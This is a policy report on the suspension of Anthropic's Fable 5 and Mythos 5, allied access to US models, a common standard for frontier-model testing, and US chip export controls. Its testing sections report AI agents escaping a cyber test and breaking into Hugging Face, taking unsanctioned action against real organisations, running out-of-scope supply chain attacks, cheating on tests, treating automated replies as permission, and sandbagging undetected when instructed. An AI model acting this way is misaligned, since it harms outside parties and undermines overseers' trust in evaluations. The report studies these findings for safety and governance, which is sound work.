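Business customers made this harder because many of them reach the model through an API, a channel that lets one program send requests to another. A company may have built Fable 5 into an internal tool that hundreds of employees and contractors use, and Anthropic sees only the tool's requests. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warns that a customer could be responsible for a deemed export if its foreign staff use such a tool, even indirectly. The order reached Anthropic on a Friday evening and took effect immediately.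 To serve only Americans, Anthropic would have needed every customer to check the citizenship of everyone using its connection.

Reddie notes that the shutdown may also have had a political purpose, since it made American customers share the loss. But that explanation isn't needed for Fable 5, which had been available to hundreds of millions of people. It is more plausible for Mythos 5, because Anthropic already knew which organisations had the model and could have asked them to keep foreign staff from using it. Even so, when the government restored Mythos 5, it approved access by organisation and let foreign employees use the model too.

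### The trusted partners scheme

The *Financial Times* first reported the scheme. Three diplomats then outlined it to Reuters, whose report appeared in The Straits Times as *G-7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models*. Officials from several countries raised the idea with the Americans, mainly Lutnick, around the summit's opening dinner on 15 June. The partners could be countries or companies, and they would use the models to strengthen their cyber defences against rivals such as China. The diplomats described no conditions. A White House official said publicly only that the president's team had "an open line of communication with our allies". On 16 June, however, the conservative outlet Human Events relayed a report under the headline *Trump admin will not give G7 allies access* (2026).

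Trusting whole countries would work differently from trusting individual companies. If Washington trusted Germany as a whole, German officials would presumably decide which banks and utilities could use a model, and would have to stop them from passing access on. If Washington trusted companies individually, it would keep control over each of them, and a German bank could lose its status without any dispute between the two governments. Lutnick's June letters suggest the second approach, since he approved named organisations and required Anthropic to report misuse.

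The United States did adopt something like this at home. Lutnick wrote on 26 June that "certain trusted partners" could have Mythos 5, but Anthropic described those partners as American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Foreign nationals were included only as employees of those organisations. Before the order, Anthropic had given Mythos to organisations in more than 15 countries, so the American list was narrower than the company's own.

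Allied governments have had to make their own arrangements. In late May, after lobbying from the EU, Anthropic offered access to ENISA, the EU's cyber security agency. The two sides then spent months negotiating the type and scope of access, and the June order complicated the talks, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). On 10 September the European Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5. ENISA did not get Mythos 5.1, a newer version that Anthropic had by then. OpenAI had been more forthcoming, and ENISA already had access to its best models, including GPT-6 Astra, according to Sfrijan's *UE obține acces la Mythos 5* (2026).

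The British AI Security Institute was among the first organisations outside the United States to test the original Mythos, but it did not get access to Mythos 5.1 either. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their newest models from the institute until American officials had tested them, according to a POLITICO report cited in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. The institute's director said it still had early access to some of the most capable models and had tested Astra before its release. On 11 October the *Telegraph* reported that Washington had dropped the request (*US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says*, 2026). Neither Trump's spokespeople nor the companies immediately confirmed the report.

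A senior American official said the reason for the September request was that the government wanted to secure US systems before sharing new models with partners. This makes sense for Washington, but it would leave American networks better protected than allied ones for a while. The delay would matter more for systems that a country has built for itself than for flaws in widely used software, since a supplier can send the same repair to customers everywhere.

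The British and European arrangements also cover less than the scheme would have. ENISA and the British institute are public bodies that test models, and their access does not directly help a French hospital or a British bank that wants to scan its own software. Neither arrangement seems to guarantee access to the next version.

### The allies' plans for their own AI

Macron's warning at Évian about an American off switch concerned foreign economies as well as the sales of American developers, according to The National Law Review. A firm that adopts a model writes software around it, trains staff to use it and drops older ways of doing the work, so a sudden cut-off costs it much more than the subscription. A contract with the developer gives little protection, since the US government stopped Anthropic from serving its foreign customers even though the company wanted to continue.

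Washington's unpredictability added to the problem. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes the quick reversal as bad for investors and no gain for security. Foreign buyers could take some comfort from how soon Fable 5 came back, but they would have struggled to predict either the order or its end.

The European and Canadian plans for homegrown AI came before the shutdown. The European Commission published its Tech Sovereignty package on 3 June, and Canada published its national AI strategy on 4 June, according to *G7 Summit Set to Kick Off Amidst Allies' Widening Rift* (Scott, 2026). Carney and European officials then used the Anthropic case to argue for the course they had already chosen.

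The European package includes proposals to expand EU-owned chip manufacturing and cloud computing, and a commitment to open-source technology. The Commission also plans "gigafactories", large computing sites for AI. Canada's strategy combines public investment in computing infrastructure across the country with closer alliances abroad. Canada had already formed a Sovereign Tech Alliance with Germany, and in April Cohere announced that it was buying the German developer Aleph Alpha. In the week before the summit, the EU also agreed to work more closely with South Korea on AI. In Scott's account, both programmes are mainly about chips, data centres and partnerships, and neither is a plan to build a single model that matches the leading American ones.

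### Access or substitutes?

There is a good short-term case for allies with limited money to secure access to American models rather than build alternatives. Critics say Europe is years behind its American rivals, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*, and a bank that wants to find flaws before attackers do needs a strong model now. The June shutdown also did less damage than it might have, because customers had been using the two models for only three days and could fall back on Claude Opus 4.8 from the same company.

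Homegrown AI would still depend heavily on American chip designs, but restrictions on chip sales mostly affect future purchases. If the US government imposed them, chips already installed in a German data centre would keep running, whereas it could have access to a hosted model cut off the same day.

The case for access is weaker if the aim is insurance, since a fallback doesn't have to be the best model. CAISI, the American testing body, judged in May that China's DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. In July it found that another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, was comparable overall to an American model released about six months earlier. GLM-5.2's developer published its weights, so anyone with enough computing power can run it without permission from the American or Chinese government. For ordinary office work or programming, an ally with its own data centres would probably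 end up less than a year behind if it lost access to American models.

However, these models are Chinese. The National Law Review warns that they carry legal risks for companies subject to American export rules and security risks that are hard to assess, and the allies are trying to avoid dependence on China too. This strengthens the case for public spending on computing and on good open-weight models from Europe or Canada. Such models would only need to be good enough to switch to, which would cost less than matching Anthropic or OpenAI.

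For cyber defence, though, allies need access to the strongest models, because last year's model is a poor substitute if attackers have this year's. The ENISA case shows how much this depends on the terms of access, since the agency waited more than three months and received a version that was no longer the latest. A country with a workable alternative can bargain for better terms, particularly since Washington wants allies to buy American. The Commerce Department supports exports of what it calls the American AI technology stack, often with public financing.

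The allies could ask for a notice period before any cut-off, or for existing customers to keep their access while officials investigate. Either would address Macron's complaint sooner than a new European model could. Washington would have to act more slowly, and it would be reluctant to do so if it believed someone was already using the model in an attack.

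## What would a common standard for frontier models contain?

A common standard would have to settle which models it covers, what dangers testers look for, who does the testing, which results call for extra safeguards, who is told about problems, and what happens to a company that breaks the rules. The EU has answered most of these questions in binding law. American and British government testing depends on developers' consent, and developers mostly set their own thresholds for extra safeguards. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, shows why these differences matter. The model behaved better than its predecessor in OpenAI's tests but worse in one set of British tests.

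### Which models and which dangers

Lawmakers usually decide which models a law covers by the amount of computing used to train them. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A California law adopted in 2025 sets a threshold ten times higher. A developer knows how much computing it used before it has tested the model, so there is little room to argue about whether the rules apply.

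But training is only part of what makes a model capable. Standard tests limit how much computing an AI agent can use while it works on a task. *Updates on AISI's work* reports that when the British AI Security Institute raised those limits, both measured capability and the apparent speed of progress changed. A model just under the training threshold could therefore be as dangerous as one above it, if a user spends enough on running it.

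The alternative is to define coverage by what a model can do. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on which safeguards a model needs, rates models as High or Critical in areas such as biology and cyber security. Capability is closer to what governments care about, but someone has to test a model to find out whether it is covered. A sensible standard would probably use training compute to decide which developers must test their models, and the test results to decide what they must do next. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, works roughly like this.

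There is little disagreement about which dangers to test for. The British institute works on cyber threats, chemical and biological weapons, and the manipulation of human behaviour, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The EU code covers these as well as radiological and nuclear weapons and loss of human control. The Hiroshima code already included most of these dangers.

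Measurements are much harder to agree on, because even the labels differ between companies. OpenAI uses "Critical" for its top level of danger, while Google DeepMind calls each threshold in its framework a "Critical Capability Level". A minister could not tell from the labels alone which company's model was more dangerous. A common standard would need to define each level by which tasks a model can do, and fix the test conditions: how much time and computing the model gets, which tools it can use, and whether its safeguards are on.

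A common standard would also need a rule on cheating. In July 2026 the institute reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability tests, so a high score may not reflect the skill the test was meant to measure.

### Who tests, and with what access

Developers test their own models first. They know the models best but also want to sell them, so most proposals include third-party evaluation. Some outside testers are private companies that the developer invites. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, one such company, Irregular, thanked OpenAI for the depth of evaluation it had been able to conduct on the model, which also shows that OpenAI controlled that depth.

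In September 2025, OpenAI described its agreements with government testers in the United States and the United Kingdom as voluntary, and the executive order of June 2026 did not change that. The joint work included attempts to get past OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse.

The American body also has much less money. CAISI, which by October 2026 had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, gets about $10 million a year, around an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to the Associated Press report in WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. To lead a standards body, as Hassabis and Amodei wanted, the United States would presumably have to spend more.

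Testers' access to a model can vary in several ways. They may get the public version or one with its safeguards switched off, which shows what the model could do for someone who got round them. They may also see the developer's own test results. Before release, outside reviewers have had anywhere from no time to more than 20 working days. A short test can miss abilities that take a long time to draw out. But each extra person with deep access increases the risk that someone steals the model or the company's trade secrets.

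A standard would also have to bind testers. During British cyber tests in 2026, AI agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The institute running the tests had given the agents live internet access to download tools and had turned off the classifiers that normally block attacks. According to OpenAI, whose GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the models involved, the institute had named some systems as off limits but had not explicitly told the agents how they could use the internet. The institute published an incident report and tightened its security.

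Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand access to a model to evaluate it, and to appoint independent experts to do the work. Neither the American nor the British testers have this power. Under the code, signatories should also bring in outside evaluators, unless they cannot find qualified ones or the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough.

Ten members share methods through the international network of institutes: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and made the United Kingdom its coordinator, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Germany and Italy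 take part only through the EU. The members have run joint testing exercises, but membership does not give an institute the right to access a model. No institute outside the United States was able to test Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 before its release, Reporter.gr reported, citing the *Wall Street Journal*.

### What a bad result leads to

A test is only useful for safety if someone has decided in advance what to do about the result. OpenAI's framework applies stricter safeguards at higher levels. The EU code asks each signatory to define its own levels of risk, say which are acceptable, and explain its choices to the Commission's AI Office. Regulators can challenge these choices, but the code sets no common pass mark. The American and British bodies report their findings, but these don't automatically trigger any safeguards.

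A good trigger would apply well before release, because a rule that applied only to products would miss risks that arise during development. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warned that risks now emerge at that stage. An agent with strong cyber skills can do damage from inside the developer's own network, as OpenAI had found out that summer.

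Incident reporting follows the same pattern. Signatories of the EU code must report serious incidents to the AI Office within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. Californian law also requires large developers to report critical incidents to the state. British developers have no such general duty. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants developers to report incidents quickly, as part of one of four "guardrails" he hopes to agree through the G20, which the United Kingdom will chair in 2027. His government's cyber security bill would require essential services, such as water and energy companies, to report serious attacks within 24 hours, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Under the parts of the bill described there, a water company attacked with an AI model would have to meet that deadline, but the model's developer would not.

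The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order it to restrict or withdraw a model. A company that breaks its own framework mostly risks its reputation, and it can rewrite the framework. OpenAI reserved the right, in the April 2025 edition of its framework, to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. That clause is a good argument for a common standard, because one careless company can weaken the promises of the others.

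| Arrangement | Models covered | Who tests | What follows a bad result | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's framework | OpenAI's own | OpenAI and outsiders it invites | Stricter safeguards or a delay | No |
| EU AI Act | General-purpose models above the computing line, or chosen by the Commission | Developer; the Commission can also test | Orders to reduce risk, restrict or withdraw; fines | Yes |
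| EU code of practice | Signatories' models that the Act covers | Developer, usually with outside evaluators | Safeguards under the developer's own risk levels | No, but signing helps show compliance |
| American centre | Models that developers submit, and open-weight models | The centre | Nothing automatic | No |
| UK institute | Models that developers submit, and open-weight models | The institute | Nothing automatic | No |
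| Network of institutes | None of its own | Members, sometimes jointly | Nothing | No |

### GPT-6 Astra under the existing rules

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, then still in development, had reached the Critical level in cyber security. Under OpenAI's framework, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on protected targets when given only a general goal.

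OpenAI acted on suspicion alone. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it promised isolated test environments, encryption of Astra's weights and monitoring of everything the model did as an agent. It also paused internal work that did not yet meet the stricter rules. Its framework required it to slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

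OpenAI had another reason to be careful after its agents escaped an internal cyber test in July and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, and held back a larger training run until 28 August.

On 1 September OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating, the first it had given any model. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the evidence. Astra scored 100% on a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 recently disclosed flaws, and Astra again did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system. It solved none of the challenges in the top difficulty class of Irregular's tests,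 but the framework does not require a model to solve every challenge.

OpenAI then decided for itself that the safeguards were good enough. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for Sol. Other systems monitor the model's actions. When they flag one, ChatGPT users may have to review it, while a task running through the API stops (Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026)). The release began on 3 September, with the most advanced cyber functions limited to a small group of testers.

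It was therefore OpenAI's own policy that slowed Astra down. Only the EU imposed comprehensive legal duties. Astra is almost certainly above the EU's computing threshold, so OpenAI had to evaluate the model, reduce its risks, secure it and report serious incidents. As a signatory of the code, it also had to send the AI Office a report on the model. But EU law does not automatically forbid a release at any cyber rating. Neither American federal law nor British law required a safety test. OpenAI had promised in August to work with unnamed "relevant government agencies", and the British institute did test Astra before the release.

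Three months after the Commerce Department closed Anthropic's Fable 5 to foreigners, OpenAI released a model that it had placed at its own highest danger level, and apparently faced no similar order. There may have been good reasons to treat the two models differently, such as better safeguards, but no published standard explains them.

#### What the British tests found

The institute published its first results on 28 September, more than three weeks after the release. It had tested whether Astra would attack software outside the scope of its task, using a simulation with the cyber classifiers off. In 29.2% of runs, Astra completed a supply chain attack, planting malicious code in software that other people rely on. The figure was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra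 still did this occasionally after the institute rewrote the instructions to specify that only listed, local systems were in scope.

OpenAI had found almost the reverse when it set traps to test whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its task. Sol did so in 56% of tests and Astra in none. Partly on this basis, OpenAI described Astra as its most aligned model to date.

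Both results can be true, because OpenAI based its traps on the Hugging Face incident and a model may learn to avoid one kind of misbehaviour but not another. Some of the gap in the British results may also reflect skill, since the percentages count completed attacks and a weaker model might try and fail. Astra often asked for permission first, which the older models never did, though it sometimes treated an automated reply as approval. The model may also have behaved differently because it detected signs of a simulation, which the institute called the main limitation of its results.

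On 9 September, before the British results came out, OpenAI added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings. The British figures illustrate this and are the best argument here for third-party evaluation, since a standard that relied on OpenAI's tests alone would have recorded a clear improvement.

The system card also reports that when OpenAI instructed Astra to hide its abilities, the model could deliberately do badly in tests without the company's monitors noticing. There is no evidence that it does this unprompted. Still, the finding matters for a common standard, because a low score is weaker evidence of safety if a model can fake it.

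In December the institute published results from its hardest cyber test, a simulated company network called Zero Energy. It spent five months building the network, didn't plant a way in, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would get through. Astra solved it in every run it completed. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in all 12 attempts, and that the median run took about 15 hours and cost $168.

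These results do not prove that AI can break into any well-defended organisation. A British official cautioned in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* that the tests ran without the usual cyber safeguards and gave no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. OpenAI replied that the institute had tested a pre-release version and that the public version had stricter protections (TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*).

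If specialists cannot build a test that lasts the year, governments should not write particular tests into an international agreement. They would do better to agree on the dangers and the consequences, and let a technical body replace the tests as needed.

### What kind of institution could run it?

Carney's suggestion, the Financial Stability Board, is the lightest model. It brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators. Members commit to letting others review whether they have carried out agreed reforms, and the board publishes the reviews. Its charter creates no legal obligations, but the board still has influence because national regulators can force banks to comply. Each year, for example, it names the world's most systemically important banks, and national regulators make those banks hold more capital.

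A stability board for AI could name the developers whose models need the closest attention, and central bankers might well support it. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, called in November for more international cooperation in testing new models, according to Cyprus Mail's *Burnham to highlight ‘huge risks’ of frontier AI* (2026). But most of the board's members would have little for their peers to review, because the main testing bodies outside the EU cannot compel a developer to do anything. Unless members first gave their regulators legal powers, the board would mostly be comparing voluntary programmes.

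Another option is an industry standards body under government supervision, which may be closest to what Hassabis had in mind. The North American electricity industry has one. For decades its reliability rules were voluntary, and breaches of them contributed to the blackout of August 2003, which hit about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Congress then made the rules enforceable. The industry still drafts them, but a federal regulator must approve them and can send them back, and companies that break them face fines. Canadian provinces apply many of the same standards under their own laws.

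This arrangement makes good use of the engineers who understand the system, and it can work across a border without a new treaty. It needs a regulator with enough expertise to recognise a weak draft and the will to reject it. An American centre with $10 million a year would find that hard against companies of OpenAI's size. The arrangement would also need a law, since the standards would have little force without a penalty for ignoring them.

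The most demanding option is an inspectorate with treaty powers, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Its inspectors can count and weigh that material. Model weights are a file that someone can copy, so AI inspectors would probably have to check what is running in large data centres. Governments would also have to let foreign inspectors into some of their most sensitive facilities.

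Even then, inspectors can only report what they find. In 1993 the agency demanded access to two North Korean sites, and North Korea refused and announced it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Inspectors therefore need powerful governments to act on their findings. Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails, so the United States looks very unlikely to agree to such a treaty for now.

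The supervised standards body seems the best fit for the G7. A stability board would be easier to set up and could start with the existing network of institutes, but it would not have constrained the release of Astra. An inspectorate might make sense later for a narrow rule that many countries accept, such as a limit on very large training runs.

### Who would own the standard?

After the Évian lunch, Mensch told POLITICO that a company could become impossible to challenge abroad "by owning the standards and enforcing them". He said the Americans were asking others to trust them to set the standards at home and then export them.

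This could happen without bad faith, because a company that has spent years building a certain kind of safeguard will tend to regard it as good practice. OpenAI's protections for Astra rely heavily on running the model on OpenAI's own servers, where the company can watch the model's reasoning, stop a task and treat suspicious accounts more strictly. A developer that publishes a model's weights, as Mistral often does, gives up these controls. If OpenAI's safeguards became the standard, an open-weight model of similar ability could not comply, however carefully its developer had trained it.

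That might be the right outcome for a model that can attack well-protected systems, but it would be harder to justify for a weaker one. A fair standard would state the result a safeguard must achieve and apply the strictest requirements only at the capability levels that need them. It would also require evidence that open-weight models are unsafe at a given level before ruling them out at that level.

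Rules also favour the big companies because a large developer can spread the cost of lawyers, evaluators and security staff over many more customers. Running a test need not be expensive, though, and most of the effort in Zero Energy went into building the test. If public institutes build the tests and share them with smaller developers, much of the disadvantage disappears. The British institute already publishes some of its testing software. It would have to keep the test problems confidential, or developers would end up training models on the answers.

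A related worry is that large developers will write lenient rules. In aviation, the precedent von der Leyen chose at Évian, American regulators let Boeing's own employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. AI developers' recent record is mixed. Executives from several of them helped draw up the Dumfries House Principles, which King Charles III presented on 4 December. The principles call on developers and deployers to share "proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms", but they are not meant to shape regulation, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).

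Governments still need the companies' expertise and have been reluctant to lose their goodwill. The British institute has said that it wants to develop best practice with industry, which could later inform formal standards, and that it is not seeking to mandate requirements. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes the institute as treading a delicate path as calls for regulation grow. It can criticise a model publicly, as it did with Astra, but it needs OpenAI to send the next one. A legal right of access would remove that problem, and developers could then advise on the tests without helping to decide the pass mark.

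Mensch has a commercial interest. Mistral had spent two years warning customers that Washington could switch off its American rivals (The Next Web, *Mistral spent two years warning the US could switch off its rivals*), and the shutdown of Anthropic's models strengthened that argument. Europe's rules also reach beyond its borders, because companies have often found it cheaper to apply EU law worldwide than to run separate products, a pattern known as the Brussels effect. *Is there still a Brussels effect for artificial intelligence* (Mok, 2025) treats the United States, China and Europe as the three powers that set the bounds of digital governance. An American company could therefore make the same complaint about the AI Act that Mensch makes about American control. He may still be right, but this suggests that the remedy is shared control rather than European control alone.

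#### Mutual recognition

Governments could also share test results without adopting a single rulebook. Under mutual recognition, each government accepts results from the others' approved testers but keeps its own law on how to respond to them. They would agree on how to run a test and on what makes a tester competent and independent. A French institute could then test a Mistral model, and American officials would accept the results without repeating the tests. The United States could still set a stricter limit than France on who may use the model.

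This would answer much of Mensch's objection, because no country would have a monopoly on testing. It would also suit the industry leaders who called in May 2025 for governments to shield technical cooperation from trade disputes (Brussels Signal, *We need trust built from standards not ‘deals’, agree AI industry leaders*, 2025). Amodei's reported package would instead put standards and the chip trade into one coalition.

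A common standard could build on work that American and British testers have already done together. They jointly evaluated an Anthropic model and OpenAI's o1 before the models' release in late 2024, and in July 2026 they published a joint assessment of the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. They have been able to agree on methods even while their governments disagreed about regulation.

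Recognition depends on trust, however, and governments can lose it. European and American aviation regulators normally rely on much of each other's work. After the 737 MAX crashes, the Europeans insisted on their own review and cleared the aircraft about two months later than the Americans. An AI agreement would need the same right to retest when something looks wrong. Governments cannot retest a closed model without access to it, so under such an agreement Washington could not repeat its September request to withhold new models from allied testers.

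## How do export controls keep AI chips from China?

The United States requires a licence to sell China advanced AI chips or the memory, machines and software needed to make them. The rules also cover chips made in Taiwan, because the factories there use American technology. The US government has tightened the rules several times since 2022, partly because Nvidia kept designing chips that fell just outside them. But in January 2026 it began to consider licences for Nvidia's H200, which is nearly seven times as fast as the chip Nvidia had made to fit the earlier limits. By early December, Congress was close to passing three bills that would restrict chip sales again, make exporters track where their chips are, and press allies to stop selling chipmaking machines to China.

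### What needs a licence

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security keeps a list of controlled goods. Four kinds matter for AI:

- Chips and computers. Entry 3A090 covers processors above certain speeds, and related entries cover the servers that contain them.
- Memory. Since December 2024 the list has included high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor.
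- Chipmaking equipment. The list covers many of the machines that print, etch, coat and inspect advanced chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) added more types.
- Software and technology. This means mainly chip design software and the know-how for making other controlled goods. The controls also apply to some software keys, as Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* explains.

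An exporter applies to the bureau for a licence, and the bureau consults other departments, such as Defense and State. Applications to export most advanced chips to China face a presumption of denial, which means officials refuse them unless the applicant has an exceptional case. Officials have no default answer under case-by-case review.

Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the buyer as well as the destination. Before November 2026 exporters needed a licence to send advanced chips to about 40 countries, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). They also needed one to supply a company headquartered in China, or in another country under an American arms embargo, wherever it operated. An exporter therefore needed a licence to send chips to a Chinese company's data centre in Ireland, but not to an Irish company's.

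The bureau also keeps an Entity List of companies and institutions that it considers a security risk. Suppliers generally need a licence to sell even ordinary American goods to anyone on the list. The bureau added 140 names in December 2024, according to *Commerce Department Strengthens Export Controls Through New Interim Rules* (2024).

Most AI chips are not shipped from the United States. TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, and another company may build them into servers in a third country. American law covers these sales through the foreign direct product rule. Roughly, a foreign seller needs an American licence if the chip is fast enough to be on the American control list, was made with American technology or a machine based on it, and is going to a destination or company that the rule covers.

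Almost every advanced chip factory uses machines from Applied Materials, Lam Research or KLA, all based in California, so nearly all leading chips meet this test. A foreign company that ignores the rule risks fines and, more seriously, losing access to the machines it depends on. When the United States used a version of the rule against Huawei in 2020, TSMC stopped taking Huawei's orders. The bureau added two more versions in December 2024, one for chipmaking equipment and one for goods going to certain companies on the Entity List.

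A factory may not know what a customer's design is for. Under a January 2025 rule, it must presume that an advanced chip is a controlled AI processor unless it can show otherwise. It can rely on a data sheet from a designer the bureau trusts, or the factory or an approved packaging company can attest that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors (Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion). In November 2026 the bureau narrowed these options for less trusted designers, depending on where they or their parent companies are based, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

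### The speed limit

The rules measure chip speed by total processing performance (TPP). The definition is in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the theoretical maximum number of multiply-and-add steps the chip can do per second, in trillions. Each step counts as two operations, hence the 2 in the formula. Data sheets usually count the same way, so 2 × MacTOPS is normally the advertised speed. The bit length is the size of the numbers the chip works with. Many chips can do twice as many operations if the numbers are half as long, and multiplying by the bit length cancels out this increase.

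The H100 can do about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. It does half as many operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives the same TPP. Nvidia also advertises a speed twice as high, but that figure assumes the chip can skip half the numbers because they are zeros, and the rule does not count this shortcut.

The second measure, performance density, is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without it, a company could sell several small chips, each under the TPP limit, for the buyer to link together. The thresholds, unchanged since October 2023, are as follows.

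| Category | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a (stricter) | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a (stricter) | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b (lighter) | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b (lighter) | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 |

A chip that meets the criteria in any row is controlled. Chips not meant for data centres are exempt if their TPP is below 4,800. The H100 has an area of 814 square millimetres and a density of 19.4, and it is at more than three times the limit in both rows of the stricter category.

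Nvidia designed the H20 for China. It does 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 296 × 8 = 2,368, just below the 2,400 threshold. Its area is the same as the H100's, which gives it a density of 2.9, also just below the 3.2 threshold for a chip of this speed. The H20 therefore met none of the table's criteria, and Nvidia could sell it to China without a licence until April 2025.

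### Chips designed around the rules

Nvidia had also adapted its chips to the original controls of October 2022, which covered a chip only if it had a TPP of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Its A800 and H800 kept the full TPP of the A100 and H100 but had slower links of 400 gigabytes per second. In the 2023 rule, the bureau replaced the link-speed test with the density test (National Law Review, 2023). It explained that chips below the 2022 limits had still been useful for training, Export Compliance Daily reported.

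The H20 sacrificed much more processing performance, with 85% less TPP than the H100. But Nvidia gave it 96 gigabytes of memory instead of 80, and increased memory speed from 3,350 gigabytes per second to about 4,000. A language model writes its answer one small piece at a time, and for each piece the chip has to read much of the model from memory, so the speed of the answer often depends on memory speed rather than calculating speed. The H20 was therefore poor for training models but could be very good for running them. The separate control on high-bandwidth memory did not stop the sale either, because it did not cover memory already packaged with a processor.

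In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China after all, because of the speed of the chip's memory and links. In July the government said it would allow the sales, and in August Nvidia agreed to give it 15% of the revenue from them in return for licences.

Companies can design chips to fall just below any published threshold. Adding more measures, such as density and memory speed, makes this harder but doesn't remove the incentive. Officials could instead decide on each chip individually, as they did with the H20, but companies would then struggle to know in advance what they may sell.

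### The tier rule and the H200

The United States originally justified the controls on military grounds. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) wrote that China was using advanced computing to plan and make military decisions faster and more accurately. In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration tried to control where chips went worldwide through the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into three tiers. The United States and 18 allies could buy chips fairly freely, China and other embargoed countries could not, and most other countries each had a limit on how many they could import.

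That middle tier included several EU members, such as Poland and Portugal. In May 2025, after protests from industry and allies, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. It did not formally repeal the rule until November 2026.

On 8 December 2025 President Trump said he would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 and a similar AMD chip, the MI325X, to China in exchange for a 25% fee, according to JD Supra (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January. For sales to users in China, it replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. An applicant must meet several conditions, including these:

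- exports will not delay orders from American customers or take up factory capacity needed for them;
- total shipments of the product to China will be no more than half of those to users in the United States;
- the buyer will vet its customers and prevent unauthorised remote use;
- an independent American laboratory will test samples from every shipment before it leaves the United States.

The testing requirement also helps the government collect its fee. Chips made in Taiwan have to pass through American customs on their way to China, and the United States charges a 25% import duty on them.

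The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 but faster memory, at 4,800 gigabytes per second. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900 and a memory speed of 6,000 gigabytes per second, so this time officials seem to have set the limits to fit existing chips. Nvidia's newer B200 is well above the limits, with a TPP of about 36,000 and a memory speed of about 8,000 gigabytes per second.

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the bureau, argued that selling the H200 under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem" (Bureau of Industry and Security (2026)). The commercial argument is reasonable, because Chinese developers who use Nvidia's chips have less reason to help build a domestic rival. But it does not address the military concerns of 2022. Most of the conditions protect American customers' supply, and the bureau relies heavily on the buyer's own checks to oversee what happens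 to the chips in China.

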